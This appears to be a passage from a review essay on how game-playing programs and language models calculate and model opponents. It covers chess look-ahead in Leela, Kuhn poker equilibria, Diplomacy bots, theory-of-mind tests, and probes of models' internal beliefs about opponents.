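Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so they showed look-ahead in some positions and don't claim it for all. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and follow more than one line, though this varies a lot with the position.

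The network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of winning chances favored the correct move. However, the last layers favored safe moves, and most of the solutions were sacrifices. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where Leela gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a slower pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers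 traced this to the network giving too much weight to defense.

Calculation may therefore have separable parts of its own, since a network can work out a line without playing it. When that happens, a test that scores only the final move underrates what the network has worked out. All of these experiments used a network trained only on chess, so they do not show whether language models also override their own look-ahead.

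### Why an equilibrium player can ignore the opponent

The best argument that calculation needs no model of the particular opponent is a short proof about two-player zero-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to zero. Let s and t be the two players' strategies in an equilibrium, and let v be what the first player earns on average when they use them. This number is called the value of the game. Because t is a best response to s, no other strategy t′ earns the opponent more against s:

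u₂(s, t′) ≤ u₂(s, t) = −v

The first player keeps whatever the opponent doesn't gain, so u₁(s, t′) ≥ v. A player who uses s therefore earns at least v on average against any opponent, even one who has read the player's source code, as long as the random draws stay secret.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that communication has no value in purely adversarial games like chess and poker. This holds for a player who sticks to the equilibrium, because no message will change what they do. But a gullible opponent, like the one who believed the announcement of scissors, can still lose points by listening.

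The proof holds only for games with exactly two players and opposed payoffs, and only if the strategy is part of an equilibrium. In large games, programs only approximate an equilibrium, some much more closely than others. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta published a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, against which even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a standard bet per hand. Other programs beat every human they play but still have serious weaknesses that a specially trained opponent can find.

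The value v can also be negative. All the guarantee then says is that the player won't lose more than that on average.

### Bluffing in a three-card game

Bluffing looks like a hard case for this argument, because a bluff seems to work by making someone believe something false. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to work through by hand. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a three-card deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Anna acts first and may bet one more chip or check, which means adding nothing. If either player bets, the other must call by matching the bet or fold and lose the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

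In one equilibrium, Anna always checks. Ben then always bets with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. The bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack cannot win if Anna calls. If Ben bets, Anna calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls one time in three with the queen.

These fractions come from simple equations. Suppose Anna holds the queen and Ben bets. He holds either the king, which he always bets, or the jack, which he bets with probability b. If she folds, she loses 1 chip. If she calls, she wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of 2(b − 1)/(1 + b). Calling and folding are equally good when 2b − 2 = −(1 + b), so b is 1/3. If Ben bluffed more often, Anna would always call with the queen. If he bluffed less often, she would always fold it, and he would win less with his kings.

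Suppose Ben has the jack and Anna, who is equally likely to have the queen or the king, has checked. If he checks too, he loses 1 chip. If he bluffs, she calls with probability c when she has the queen, and the bluff earns (1 − 3c)/2 − 1 chips on average. This equals −1, the same as checking, when c is 1/3.

With these strategies Ben wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If he stopped bluffing and changed nothing else, Anna could fold every queen to a bet and start betting her kings, and Ben would lose 1/18 per hand. Other equilibria have the same value. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives the whole family, in which Anna may also bluff with the jack up to a third of the time, as long as she bets her kings three times as often.

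*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) describes these equilibria as containing elements of deceptive behavior, but the equations contain only cards, chips and probabilities. A program that runs regret matching at each decision in the game will reach an equilibrium, including its bluffs, without storing anything about what Anna thinks or what she thinks Ben has.

The program does have a model of Anna, because it computes her strategy along with Ben's, but the model is the same for every Anna. It follows from the payoffs and doesn't change with how she plays. The program therefore does no opponent modeling in the sense of inferring something about the player it is facing. This means that bluffing at the right rate doesn't show that an AI model has any insight into other minds. The same applies to the bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun built to test social ability,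 since that game also has an equilibrium.

Full-sized poker has been much harder for language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had them play two-player no-limit hold'em against a program that approximates an equilibrium. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 were still far below the program's level, though much better than earlier models. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (2026) reported expert-level play against the same program, using models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 without extra training or a solver.

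### What safety costs against weak players

The guarantee is a floor, and a player who settles for it may leave a lot on the table. Against the opponent who plays rock too often, the equilibrium earns nothing and paper earns 0.4 points a round. Murgoci and colleagues calculated the same comparison for Kuhn's game, in chips per hand, averaged over both seats:

| Opponent | Equilibrium earns | Best response earns |
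|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Calls too often | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Always bluffs with the jack and always calls with the queen | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Bets and calls only with the king | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The zeros follow from the equations above. Anna calls with the queen just often enough to make bluffing and checking equally good for Ben, so he loses nothing by bluffing every time. To take advantage of this habit, she would have to notice it and always call with the queen. Ben could then take advantage of her by no longer bluffing.

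Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, a program that reads a record of earlier hands against the current opponent. They trained it against seven flawed players, including the four in the table, and against versions of itself. It won about 0.38 chips a hand from the seven, while a perfect response to each would average about 0.41. When they hid the record, its winnings fell to 0.09, close to the 0.08 that an equilibrium strategy earns. In a somewhat larger poker game, hiding the record cut the winnings by about half. The network and its training were the same with and without the record, so the extra winnings must have come from information about the opponent.

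### More than two players

The proof does not hold with three players. An equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by changing strategy alone, and with three players, a change that gains one player nothing can still hurt another. In a three-player version of Kuhn's game, there are equilibria where the player who acts second can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without reducing their own or leaving equilibrium, so a player can lose winnings without making a mistake. Even without the guarantee, programs trained by self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves, have done very well at six-player poker, where there is little to gain from cooperating.

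Shared interests cause a different problem. Two friends who want to meet can both go to the station or both go to the park, and either is an equilibrium. If one goes to the station and the other to the park, they miss each other even though each correctly calculated an equilibrium. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strategy from one equilibrium is just as safe against a strategy from another. When interests are shared, a player has to know which equilibrium the others are playing, and may not be able to work that out from the payoffs.

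### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy has let researchers test this on a large scale. Seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold, carry an army across water or support another unit, even a rival's. An attack often needs support to succeed, and the support counts only if it matches the attacker's order exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they have to cooperate by guessing each other's orders.

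Early successes relied on records of human play. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) added a search one turn ahead to such a network. The resulting program, SearchBot, ranked in the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website.

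*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned from self-play alone, without human data. On each turn, a network proposes some plausible orders for every player, regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them, and the program chooses its own orders from that equilibrium. The result is also used to train the next version of the network.

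DORA played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, against several of the best human specialists, who could practice against it first. It averaged 78% of the points over 26 games, after a correction for luck. Its strategy was still some way from an equilibrium, since an opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the time.

With seven players, an average performance earns one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot got 11.0%, and a single SearchBot among six DORAs got 1.1%. Each program did badly against copies of the other, so DORA's low score doesn't mean SearchBot was stronger in general. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. A single copy of one version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other, so even two runs of the same method had learned incompatible ways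 to play.

The test with people came a year later. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous humans, from beginners to experts. These were the results for three of the four programs:

| Program | What it assumed about the others in training | Average score | Rank among 43 |
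|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | They play like DORA | 13% | 32 |
| BRBot | They play like a network that imitates humans | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-High | They play like humans, but with fewer mistakes | 27% | 1 |

BRBot computes an approximate best response to a model of human play. Diplodocus-High comes from a training method in which each simulated player maximizes its score minus a penalty for straying from what a human would do. The size of the penalty varies from player to player, so some play more like humans and others pursue score more aggressively. Diplodocus-High uses a very small penalty when choosing its own moves.

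Each program played only 50 games. The gap between DORA and BRBot is about two standard errors, and the gap between BRBot and Diplodocus-High could easily be luck, although Diplodocus-High also beat BRBot by 28% to 18% in a much larger comparison among programs. DORA's assumptions about people may not be its only weakness. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", for example by failing to allow for vindictiveness. Another thought it blundered even when acting alone. Still, poor calculation can't easily explain the 2021 results, because DORA beat SearchBot by a wide margin when the other players were also DORAs.

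How well calculation works without a model of the other players therefore depends on the type of game. A program for chess or two-player poker can be safe against any opponent without a model of how they play, and needs one only to win more from weak opponents. In seven-player Diplomacy, a program's calculations aren't much use without a good model of how people play. Most situations in which companies might use a language model, such as negotiating a supply contract, are more like Diplomacy, because both sides can gain from a deal and could agree on many different ones. A model's results at chess, or at poker against a near-equilibrium opponent, are a fairly clean measure of its calculation, but they don't show whether it could predict what a supplier would do.

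## Opponent modeling: predicting others and adapting to them

A buyer can predict a supplier's behavior in several ways. The buyer may notice that the supplier cuts prices in the last week of every quarter, or may work out that the sales staff have quarterly targets. The buyer may also guess what the supplier believes about the buyer, such as how many other offers the buyer has. All of this is opponent modeling, but it saves money only if the buyer changes an offer because of it.

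### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer and colleagues distinguish predicting what others will do from adapting to it. They define a score for each, literal theory of mind for prediction and functional theory of mind for adaptation.

The literal score is the distance between what the other player did and what the model predicted. In their experiments, it is the percentage of moves the model predicted correctly. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tests this kind of prediction without having the model play. The model watches two programs play rock-paper-scissors and tries to identify each one's strategy.

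The functional score, called regret, is the sum of r*ₜ − rₜ over all rounds, where r*ₜ is what the best strategy against this particular partner earns in round t and rₜ is what the model earned. A perfect score is zero. Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of a hypothetical player who always makes the best response to the model's predictions. If the partner always plays the same move, the model's regret is the total loss from the earlier accounting, and the hypothetical player's regret is the forecast cost.

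An agent can do well on both scores without representing anyone's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they want to describe what an agent can do, whatever the mechanism. But they want the game to require adaptation. To check that it does, they propose taking the best strategy against one partner, playing it against another partner drawn at random, and averaging the regret. In rock-paper-scissors with partners that each repeat a single move, the average regret is 1 point a round, the same as for random play.

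### Why a good prediction may mislead

Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken". The tests copy those for people, so they ask the model to predict what somebody will think or do. A correct prediction indicates how the model itself will act only if the model reasons the same way when it answers a question and when it chooses a move. Psychologists assume this consistency in people, but Riemer and colleagues argue that language models lack it. Models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and they do poorly when several types of question require the same underlying reasoning. A high score can therefore mislead anyone who wants to let the model act.

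The weakest premise is that people are consistent. Xie and colleagues cite a caution from research on human theory of mind that a person may have the concepts of belief and desire without using them spontaneously. But the argument only requires models to be inconsistent. If people are inconsistent too, the human tests are less informative than psychologists thought, though this wouldn't make the tests for models any more informative.

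The conclusion matters less when a model is used only for forecasting. A manager who only wants to predict what a competitor will do, and will make the decision personally, can rely on literal theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues grant this, but point out that people often decide how much freedom to give a model by how reliable they expect its decisions to be, and a prediction test is poor evidence of how well it decides.

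### Old models against very simple partners

Llama-2 70B Chat was one of several open models that Riemer and colleagues tested against partners that always made the same move. These are some of their other results for rock-paper-scissors, including those of a simple program that counts past moves and tries out its options:

| Player | Moves predicted | Points lost per round | Loss if it had followed its predictions |
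|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Falcon 40B (2023) | 96.2% | 0.973 | 0.056 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Falcon predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played about as badly as chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this to a player who correctly predicts rock and then plays scissors. The small DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, often predicted incorrectly but played as well as the counting program.

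Mixtral is better at predicting and DeepSeek is better at playing, a pattern that separate abilities would produce. However, the prediction scores depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. Mixtral scored 96.7% when Riemer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% when they asked for the same prediction in a question, and to 33.5%, the level of guessing, when they asked it to reason step by step first. A difference in format could therefore account for much of the pattern.

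DeepSeek's good play also did not extend to partners that reacted to the previous round. Against them, it lost 0.906 points a round, not much better than random play, while the counting program lost 0.224.

These models are roughly two to three years old, and Riemer and colleagues tested no closed models, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. There is some sign that newer models have the same problem. *ToMAS* (2026) cites work on simulated households in which frontier models could report what a partner believed but scored 0% on the hardest tests of acting on that knowledge.

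### Is a failure to adapt a failure of opponent modeling?

A model that plays badly against a predictable partner may have predicted the partner's moves correctly and then miscalculated its response. It also may not have been trying to maximize its payoff, since the standard prompts in these experiments list the payoffs but don't include an instruction to maximize them.

Riemer and colleagues ran an experiment with Llama-3 70B, from 2024, that helps to tell these explanations apart. In some conditions they told the model exactly what its partner was about to do, which leaves nothing to predict. These are its losses in rock-paper-scissors:

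| What the prompt contained | Points lost per round |
|---|---|
| Payoff rules and history | 0.444 |
| The same, plus the partner's next move | 0.238 |
| The same, plus a request to maximize points | 0.153 |
| As in the row above, but without the payoff rules | 0.103 |
| As two rows above, but without the history | 1.275 |

Telling the model its partner's next move removed a little under half of the loss, and asking it to get the most points removed some more. The remaining loss can't be a failure to predict, because the model already had the next move. In the last two rows, the model did worse than random play when it had the payoff rules and the partner's next move but no history. It did better than in any other condition in the table when it had the history but no rules. These results suggest that it repeated moves that had won before and couldn't work out a winning move from the rules.

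The objection is therefore largely right for this model, because much of its poor "functional theory of mind" was poor calculation. The functional score depends on both opponent modeling and calculation, so it can't be used alone to tell which is missing. The narrower point about tests still holds, since a high prediction score was a poor guide to how well the model played, whatever the reason.

Motives are a bigger problem in the prisoner's dilemma, which Riemer and colleagues also used. Against a partner that always cooperates, betrayal earns 10 points and cooperation earns 8. A model that cooperates has a regret of 2 points a round and so counts as failing to adapt, though it may have understood its partner and chosen to be nice. Betrayal is also the best response to a partner that always betrays, so a model can play perfectly against both partners without any opponent modeling. The game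 with these partners therefore scores zero on the check that Riemer and colleagues propose.

### Habits, causes and plans

The counting program exploits a habit of its opponent without representing the opponent's beliefs or desires, which is enough for opponent modeling but not for theory of mind. This kind of model is associative, meaning that it links situations to the actions that have usually followed them. A causal model represents the beliefs and desires that produce the actions, so it can also predict what the opponent would do if a belief or desire changed.

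A model that captures only a pattern in someone's behavior is hard to tell apart from one that captures the reason for it until the situation changes. A buyer who has only noticed a supplier's end-of-quarter discounts will make the same forecast as a buyer who knows about the sales targets behind them. If the supplier abolishes the targets, only the second buyer will stop expecting discounts. To find out which kind of model an AI system has, an experimenter needs to change the situation and see whether the system's forecasts change in the right way.

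Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, asked several recent language models to predict people's choices in one game, then tested whether the models could apply what they had learned about a player's motives, such as greed or dislike of risk, in another. In the first game, the best models predicted almost as accurately as people do. But their accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and, unlike people, they did not carry the player's motives over to the second game. These models apparently learned neither the player's habits nor the causes behind them. Their accuracy may have come from a general idea of how people play, which a language model could easily pick up from its training text.

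Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, say that research has neglected another use of a causal model, which is to plan how to change what someone thinks or feels. People use theory of mind to predict that a friend will be angry after sitting in traffic, but also to choose how to cheer the friend up. Such planning requires searching through a vast number of things one could say or do, including things one has never tried. Ho and colleagues argue that this takes an abstract causal model, which they contrast with statistical prediction and with repeating whatever has worked before.

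Wu, Schulz and Saxe, in *How to Change a Mind*, point out an asymmetry that follows from modeling a person's beliefs and desires. Getting someone to open the fridge for juice requires making sure that they both want juice and believe it's in the fridge. Removing either the desire or the belief is enough to stop them. Someone who has only noticed that thirsty people open fridges has no reason to expect this asymmetry.

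Planning theory of mind also includes finding out what one doesn't yet know. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tests this with a task in which a persuader has to ask questions to learn what the listener knows and wants before choosing which facts to reveal. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 failed at this kind of reasoning but still persuaded people well, so successful persuasion does not require it.

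### Modeling a player who is modeling you

A counting program does well against a partner that ignores it. If the partner is also watching and adapting, the program's forecasts must account for the partner's forecasts. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, note that this recursion arises only when players' choices affect one another.

Psychologists classify players who model their opponents by order. An order-0 player assumes the opponent has a habit, which may gradually change, and estimates it from past moves. An order-1 player assumes the opponent is an order-0 player. *Reading wild minds*, a comparison of seven primate species, explains that the order-1 player has to work out what the opponent has learned from the moves so far. It doesn't know in advance how fast the opponent revises its estimates or how randomly it chooses, and can infer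 both only from the opponent's choices.

Take the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, in which both players choose at the same time and the seeker tries to match the hider. Suppose that in ten rounds the hider has gone left seven times, and the seeker has gone right six times. In the next round, they would reason as follows:

| Player | Assumption about the other | Forecast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
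| Order-0 seeker | Has a habit | Hider goes left | Left |
| Order-0 hider | Has a habit | Seeker goes right | Left |
| Order-1 seeker | Is an order-0 hider | Hider goes left | Left |
| Order-1 hider | Is an order-0 seeker | Seeker goes left | Right |

The order-0 and order-1 seekers make the same choice for different reasons, so no experimenter could tell them apart from this round alone.

An order-2 seeker must also work out whether the hider is of order 0 or order 1. According to *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism*, players of order 2 and above have to learn both the opponent's order and how it learns. They do this by giving each possible order a probability and raising the probability of those that predict the opponent's moves well.

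Suppose the order-2 seeker thinks the hider is equally likely to be order 0 or order 1, and calculates that an order-0 hider would go left with probability 0.8 and an order-1 hider with probability 0.3. The average probability of left is 0.55, so the seeker goes left, but the hider goes right. An order-0 hider would have done this with probability 0.2 and an order-1 hider with probability 0.7, so the seeker raises its probability that the hider is order 1 from 0.5 to 0.7/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.78. If the two forecasts stayed the same, the seeker would put the chance of left in the next round at 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.41, and would switch to the right.

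The programs that Xie and colleagues use as opponents carry 2 numbers from round to round at order 0, 13 at order 1 and 37 at order 2. The experimenters can read these numbers, so they know what each opponent believes at every moment. This allowed them to find that GPT-5.4 was better at using a belief they supplied than at inferring one from play.

Economists have a similar-looking idea called level-k reasoning. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level-0 and picks 33, and a level-2 player expects everyone else to be level-1 and picks 22. In cognitive hierarchy models, a player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels, so someone who expects equal numbers of level-0 and level-1 players would pick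 about 28.

These models describe how people reason about a game they may play only once, while the recursive models above describe how players learn about each other over many rounds. The numbering also differs, because a level-0 player doesn't forecast anything, while an order-0 player forecasts a habit and responds to it. An order-0 player is therefore closer to level 1.

Level-k reasoning can require calculation alone or opponent modeling as well, depending on what the player knows. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of both cases. In the first, the prompt explains the opponent's reasoning in nested sentences, and the model has to count the levels and work out its reply. In the second, the model gets no description and can only look up what the opponent chose in earlier games against others. A model that does well in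 the first case and badly in the second can calculate a reply but can't infer how its opponent reasons from those earlier choices.

### A player who wants to look guilty

People's behavior is sometimes a poor guide to what they want. In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves. They kill someone every night, and each day the whole group votes on whom to expel. In this game, though, anyone who behaves suspiciously is probably a werewolf, so players can do well by voting against whoever seems most suspicious, without thinking about what anyone wants.

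*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester to the game Werewolf. The Jester wins only if the others vote to expel the Jester, in which case everyone else loses immediately. Suspicious behavior may therefore come from a werewolf who is hiding badly or from a Jester who is acting. The werewolves are best placed to tell the two apart, because they know each other. If the most suspicious player isn't a fellow werewolf, it is either an unlucky villager or the Jester, so voting to expel that player risks defeat.

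Mittal ran 60 ten-player games, with one model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B) playing every role in each game. The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped expel the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, compared with 30–40% for Llama's and 20–30% for DeepSeek's. This happened even though the prompts had warned players not to expel someone just for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester.

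GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games when an extra villager replaced the Jester. They won 35% of the games with the Jester, which also assigned the roles at random. A third side that can win will take victories from the others even when everyone plays well, and the study has no human players or expert program for comparison, so the difference does not directly measure the missing inference about other players' aims, although Mittal interprets it that way. The werewolves may also have just been bad at Werewolf, since they lost all 11 games without a Jester.

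The werewolves' votes are better evidence, but they can also be explained another way. Expelling a villager brings the werewolves closer to winning, and voting with the majority keeps them hidden. A werewolf has to weigh these benefits against the risk that the suspect is the Jester, and may misjudge the trade-off even if it suspects this. Asking the players during the game what they think the others believe would help, and Mittal mentions this as a possible addition.

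The players may also have had little evidence to work from. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, about what random guessing among four roles would give.

### People and language models in the same games

Experimenters can also try to infer what kind of opponent modeling produced a player's choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this for people and four language models in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Mentalization is another word for theory of mind. They tested the models between August and October 2025.

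In their first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Working pays off if the employer inspects, and shirking pays off if not. The employer was a program that learned the employee's habits and also allowed for the effect of its own moves on what the employee would expect. Each game lasted 150 rounds. Some of the models also played in a second condition, in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. These were the average earnings per round, out of a possible 50 cents:

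| Player | Plain prompt | With prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

The 67 human participants, who played for points, averaged the equivalent of about 27. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with predictions differed significantly from them.

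All three models earned much more when they made a prediction first, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek earned more because it became harder to exploit, not because it got better at predicting its opponent. Under the plain prompt, it shirked in almost 99% of rounds, so the employer learned to inspect. When it had to predict first, it varied its choices and earned about half of the available money, which is what a player gets by acting on predictions that are right half of the time.

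To infer how the players reasoned, Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to their choices and compared how well each predicted choices not used in the fitting. The choices of people and GPT-5 best fit a model in which the employee tracks the employer's habits and considers how their own moves change the employer's expectations. With the plain prompt, the choices of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek best fit a model in which the player repeats whatever has been rewarded and doesn't represent the opponent at all.

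The best-fitting of several models can still describe a player's choices poorly. When Sohail and colleagues used the best-fitting model for DeepSeek to simulate new games, the simulated player worked in 66% of rounds, while the real one worked in 1.4%. The same sophisticated model best fitted both people's choices and Gemini's when Gemini predicted first, though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance. A good fit therefore describes the pattern of a player's choices, but doesn't show that the player understands its opponent or performs the model's calculation.

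The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of levels 0, 1 and 2, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 earned more than people at every level. It also did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek much worse. According to the fitted models, GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one level above its opponent at all three levels, while people and DeepSeek did so reliably only against the level-0 program.

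This is the best evidence so far that a language model can adapt to how deeply its opponent reasons, but it is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 does so. Players who reasoned at the right level more often, according to the fitted models, did not earn significantly more, either among people or among copies of GPT-5. GPT-5 also had the last ten rounds in its prompt and no time limit, whereas people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds, so some of its advantage may come from memory and more time to calculate.

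## Where play breaks down between belief and action

Players use opponent modeling to forecast what an opponent will do from the history of play, and calculation to find the best response to that forecast. An experiment that checks each step can therefore show which ability failed, as long as the experimenter can learn the player's forecast, most simply by asking the player.

### Correct predictions that players don't use

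Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, scored a model's forecasts and its moves separately. In their game, the opponent earns more from action Y than from action X whatever the model does, so the model should expect Y and choose its own best action against Y. Sometimes the model just chose. Sometimes it first predicted the opponent's action and then chose in the same conversation. In a third version, the prompt told it the opponent's action. These are the ranges of correct answers over four payoff tables, with 20 attempts at each:

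| Model | Move, when just choosing | Forecast | Move, after own forecast | Move, after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10–50% | 95–100% | 25–65% | 80–95% |
| GPT-4 | 0–10% | 95–100% | 60–75% | 100% |

GPT-4 nearly always predicted the opponent correctly. It always chose well when the prompt supplied that prediction, but it often chose badly after making the prediction itself. Fan and colleagues read through the failures and found two kinds. GPT-3.5 mostly ignored its forecast and chose the action with the higher average payoff. GPT-4 more often changed its forecast when choosing. Its move may then have been a good response to the new forecast, so the apparent failure of calculation may be a failure to stick to a belief.

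When GPT-4 simply chose an action, it scored far below the 50% expected by chance. Fan and colleagues swapped the two actions' payoffs in half of the attempts, so a preference for one label would also have produced a score of 50%. Something in the payoffs must have led GPT-4 to the wrong action.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a similar failure in a game where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If their choices match, the player who prefers that option earns 10 points and the other earns 7; otherwise, both earn nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, earning 10 points in half of the rounds and nothing in the rest. It averaged 5 points per round,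 but would have averaged 8.5 by following the program's pattern.

GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it each round what the program would do next, it answered correctly from round 5 onward, or by round 3 when the prompt described the match as one between two other players. A stubborn negotiator might also keep choosing their favorite in the hope that the other side gives in, and GPT-4 could not know that this partner never would. But GPT-4 coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, including with human partners. The request adds no information about the partner, which suggests that GPT-4 had been failing to use a prediction it could make. However, asking for a prediction can help even when the prediction is poor, as it did for DeepSeek in the game against the employer.

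People also fail to act on their own forecasts. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three actions for each player and asked them what they expected their opponents to do. Their moves were largely inconsistent with their stated beliefs. According to the working-paper version, people failed to best-respond to those beliefs in almost half of the games, whereas someone choosing at random would fail in two thirds.

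Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker propose that people see a game differently when they state beliefs than when they play. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking, apparently because being asked about the opponent made people pay more attention to the opponent's incentives. If so, asking for a forecast can produce one that the player didn't have when choosing a move. A mismatch between the stated forecast and the move would then be poor evidence of bad calculation, in people or in models.

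### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Researchers can look for a language model's forecast without asking the model for it. The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues gave three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) a history of play and recorded the numbers in an intermediate layer just before each model produced its next move.

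A linear probe takes this list of numbers, h, and computes Wh + b. If the answer should be a set of probabilities, the probe rescales the result to add up to one. Training chooses the weights W and the constants b to bring the output as close as possible to something the experimenters know but didn't give the model, such as the opponent's true strategy. The researchers then test the probe on games they didn't use for training. The language model stays the same throughout.

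Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's output the model's internal belief and compare it with its verbal belief, the answer the model gives when asked. They used three kinds of game. The first was the two-action game described earlier, with random payoffs and an opponent that chose each move with fixed probabilities. The second was a three-player version of Kuhn's poker with 20 cards. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the chameleon tries to blend in.

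Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal beliefs about the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the two-action game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. Verbal beliefs were more accurate only about the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder probe that they couldn't train on the answers.

This comparison favors the probe, which is trained on many games labeled with the right answers, while the model has to answer without practice. The probe might even be doing the inference itself. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same simple kind of predictor on the payoffs and past moves, without the language model. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart, so the language model must have computed something about both. For the opponent's strategy, however, the simple predictor did almost as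 well as the probe, which makes sense because counting the opponent's past moves gives most of the answer.

It is less clear why the models' stated estimates differ from the internal estimates that probes find. Chatbot training doesn't seem to be the main reason, since versions of Qwen3 without it mostly showed the same difference. Models may be bad at turning an internal estimate into a stated percentage.

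Models' internal beliefs about their opponents also have limits. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent by how often each played A, probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. It stayed low or fell further when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each would play. The probes also learned the opponent's first and latest moves much faster than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between.

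The models also became worse at revising their beliefs as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63, and both types are equally likely at first. If the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, raising its probability from 50% to 69%. A second play of A raises it to 84%. Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' changes of belief in log odds and compared them with the changes that Bayes' rule requires.

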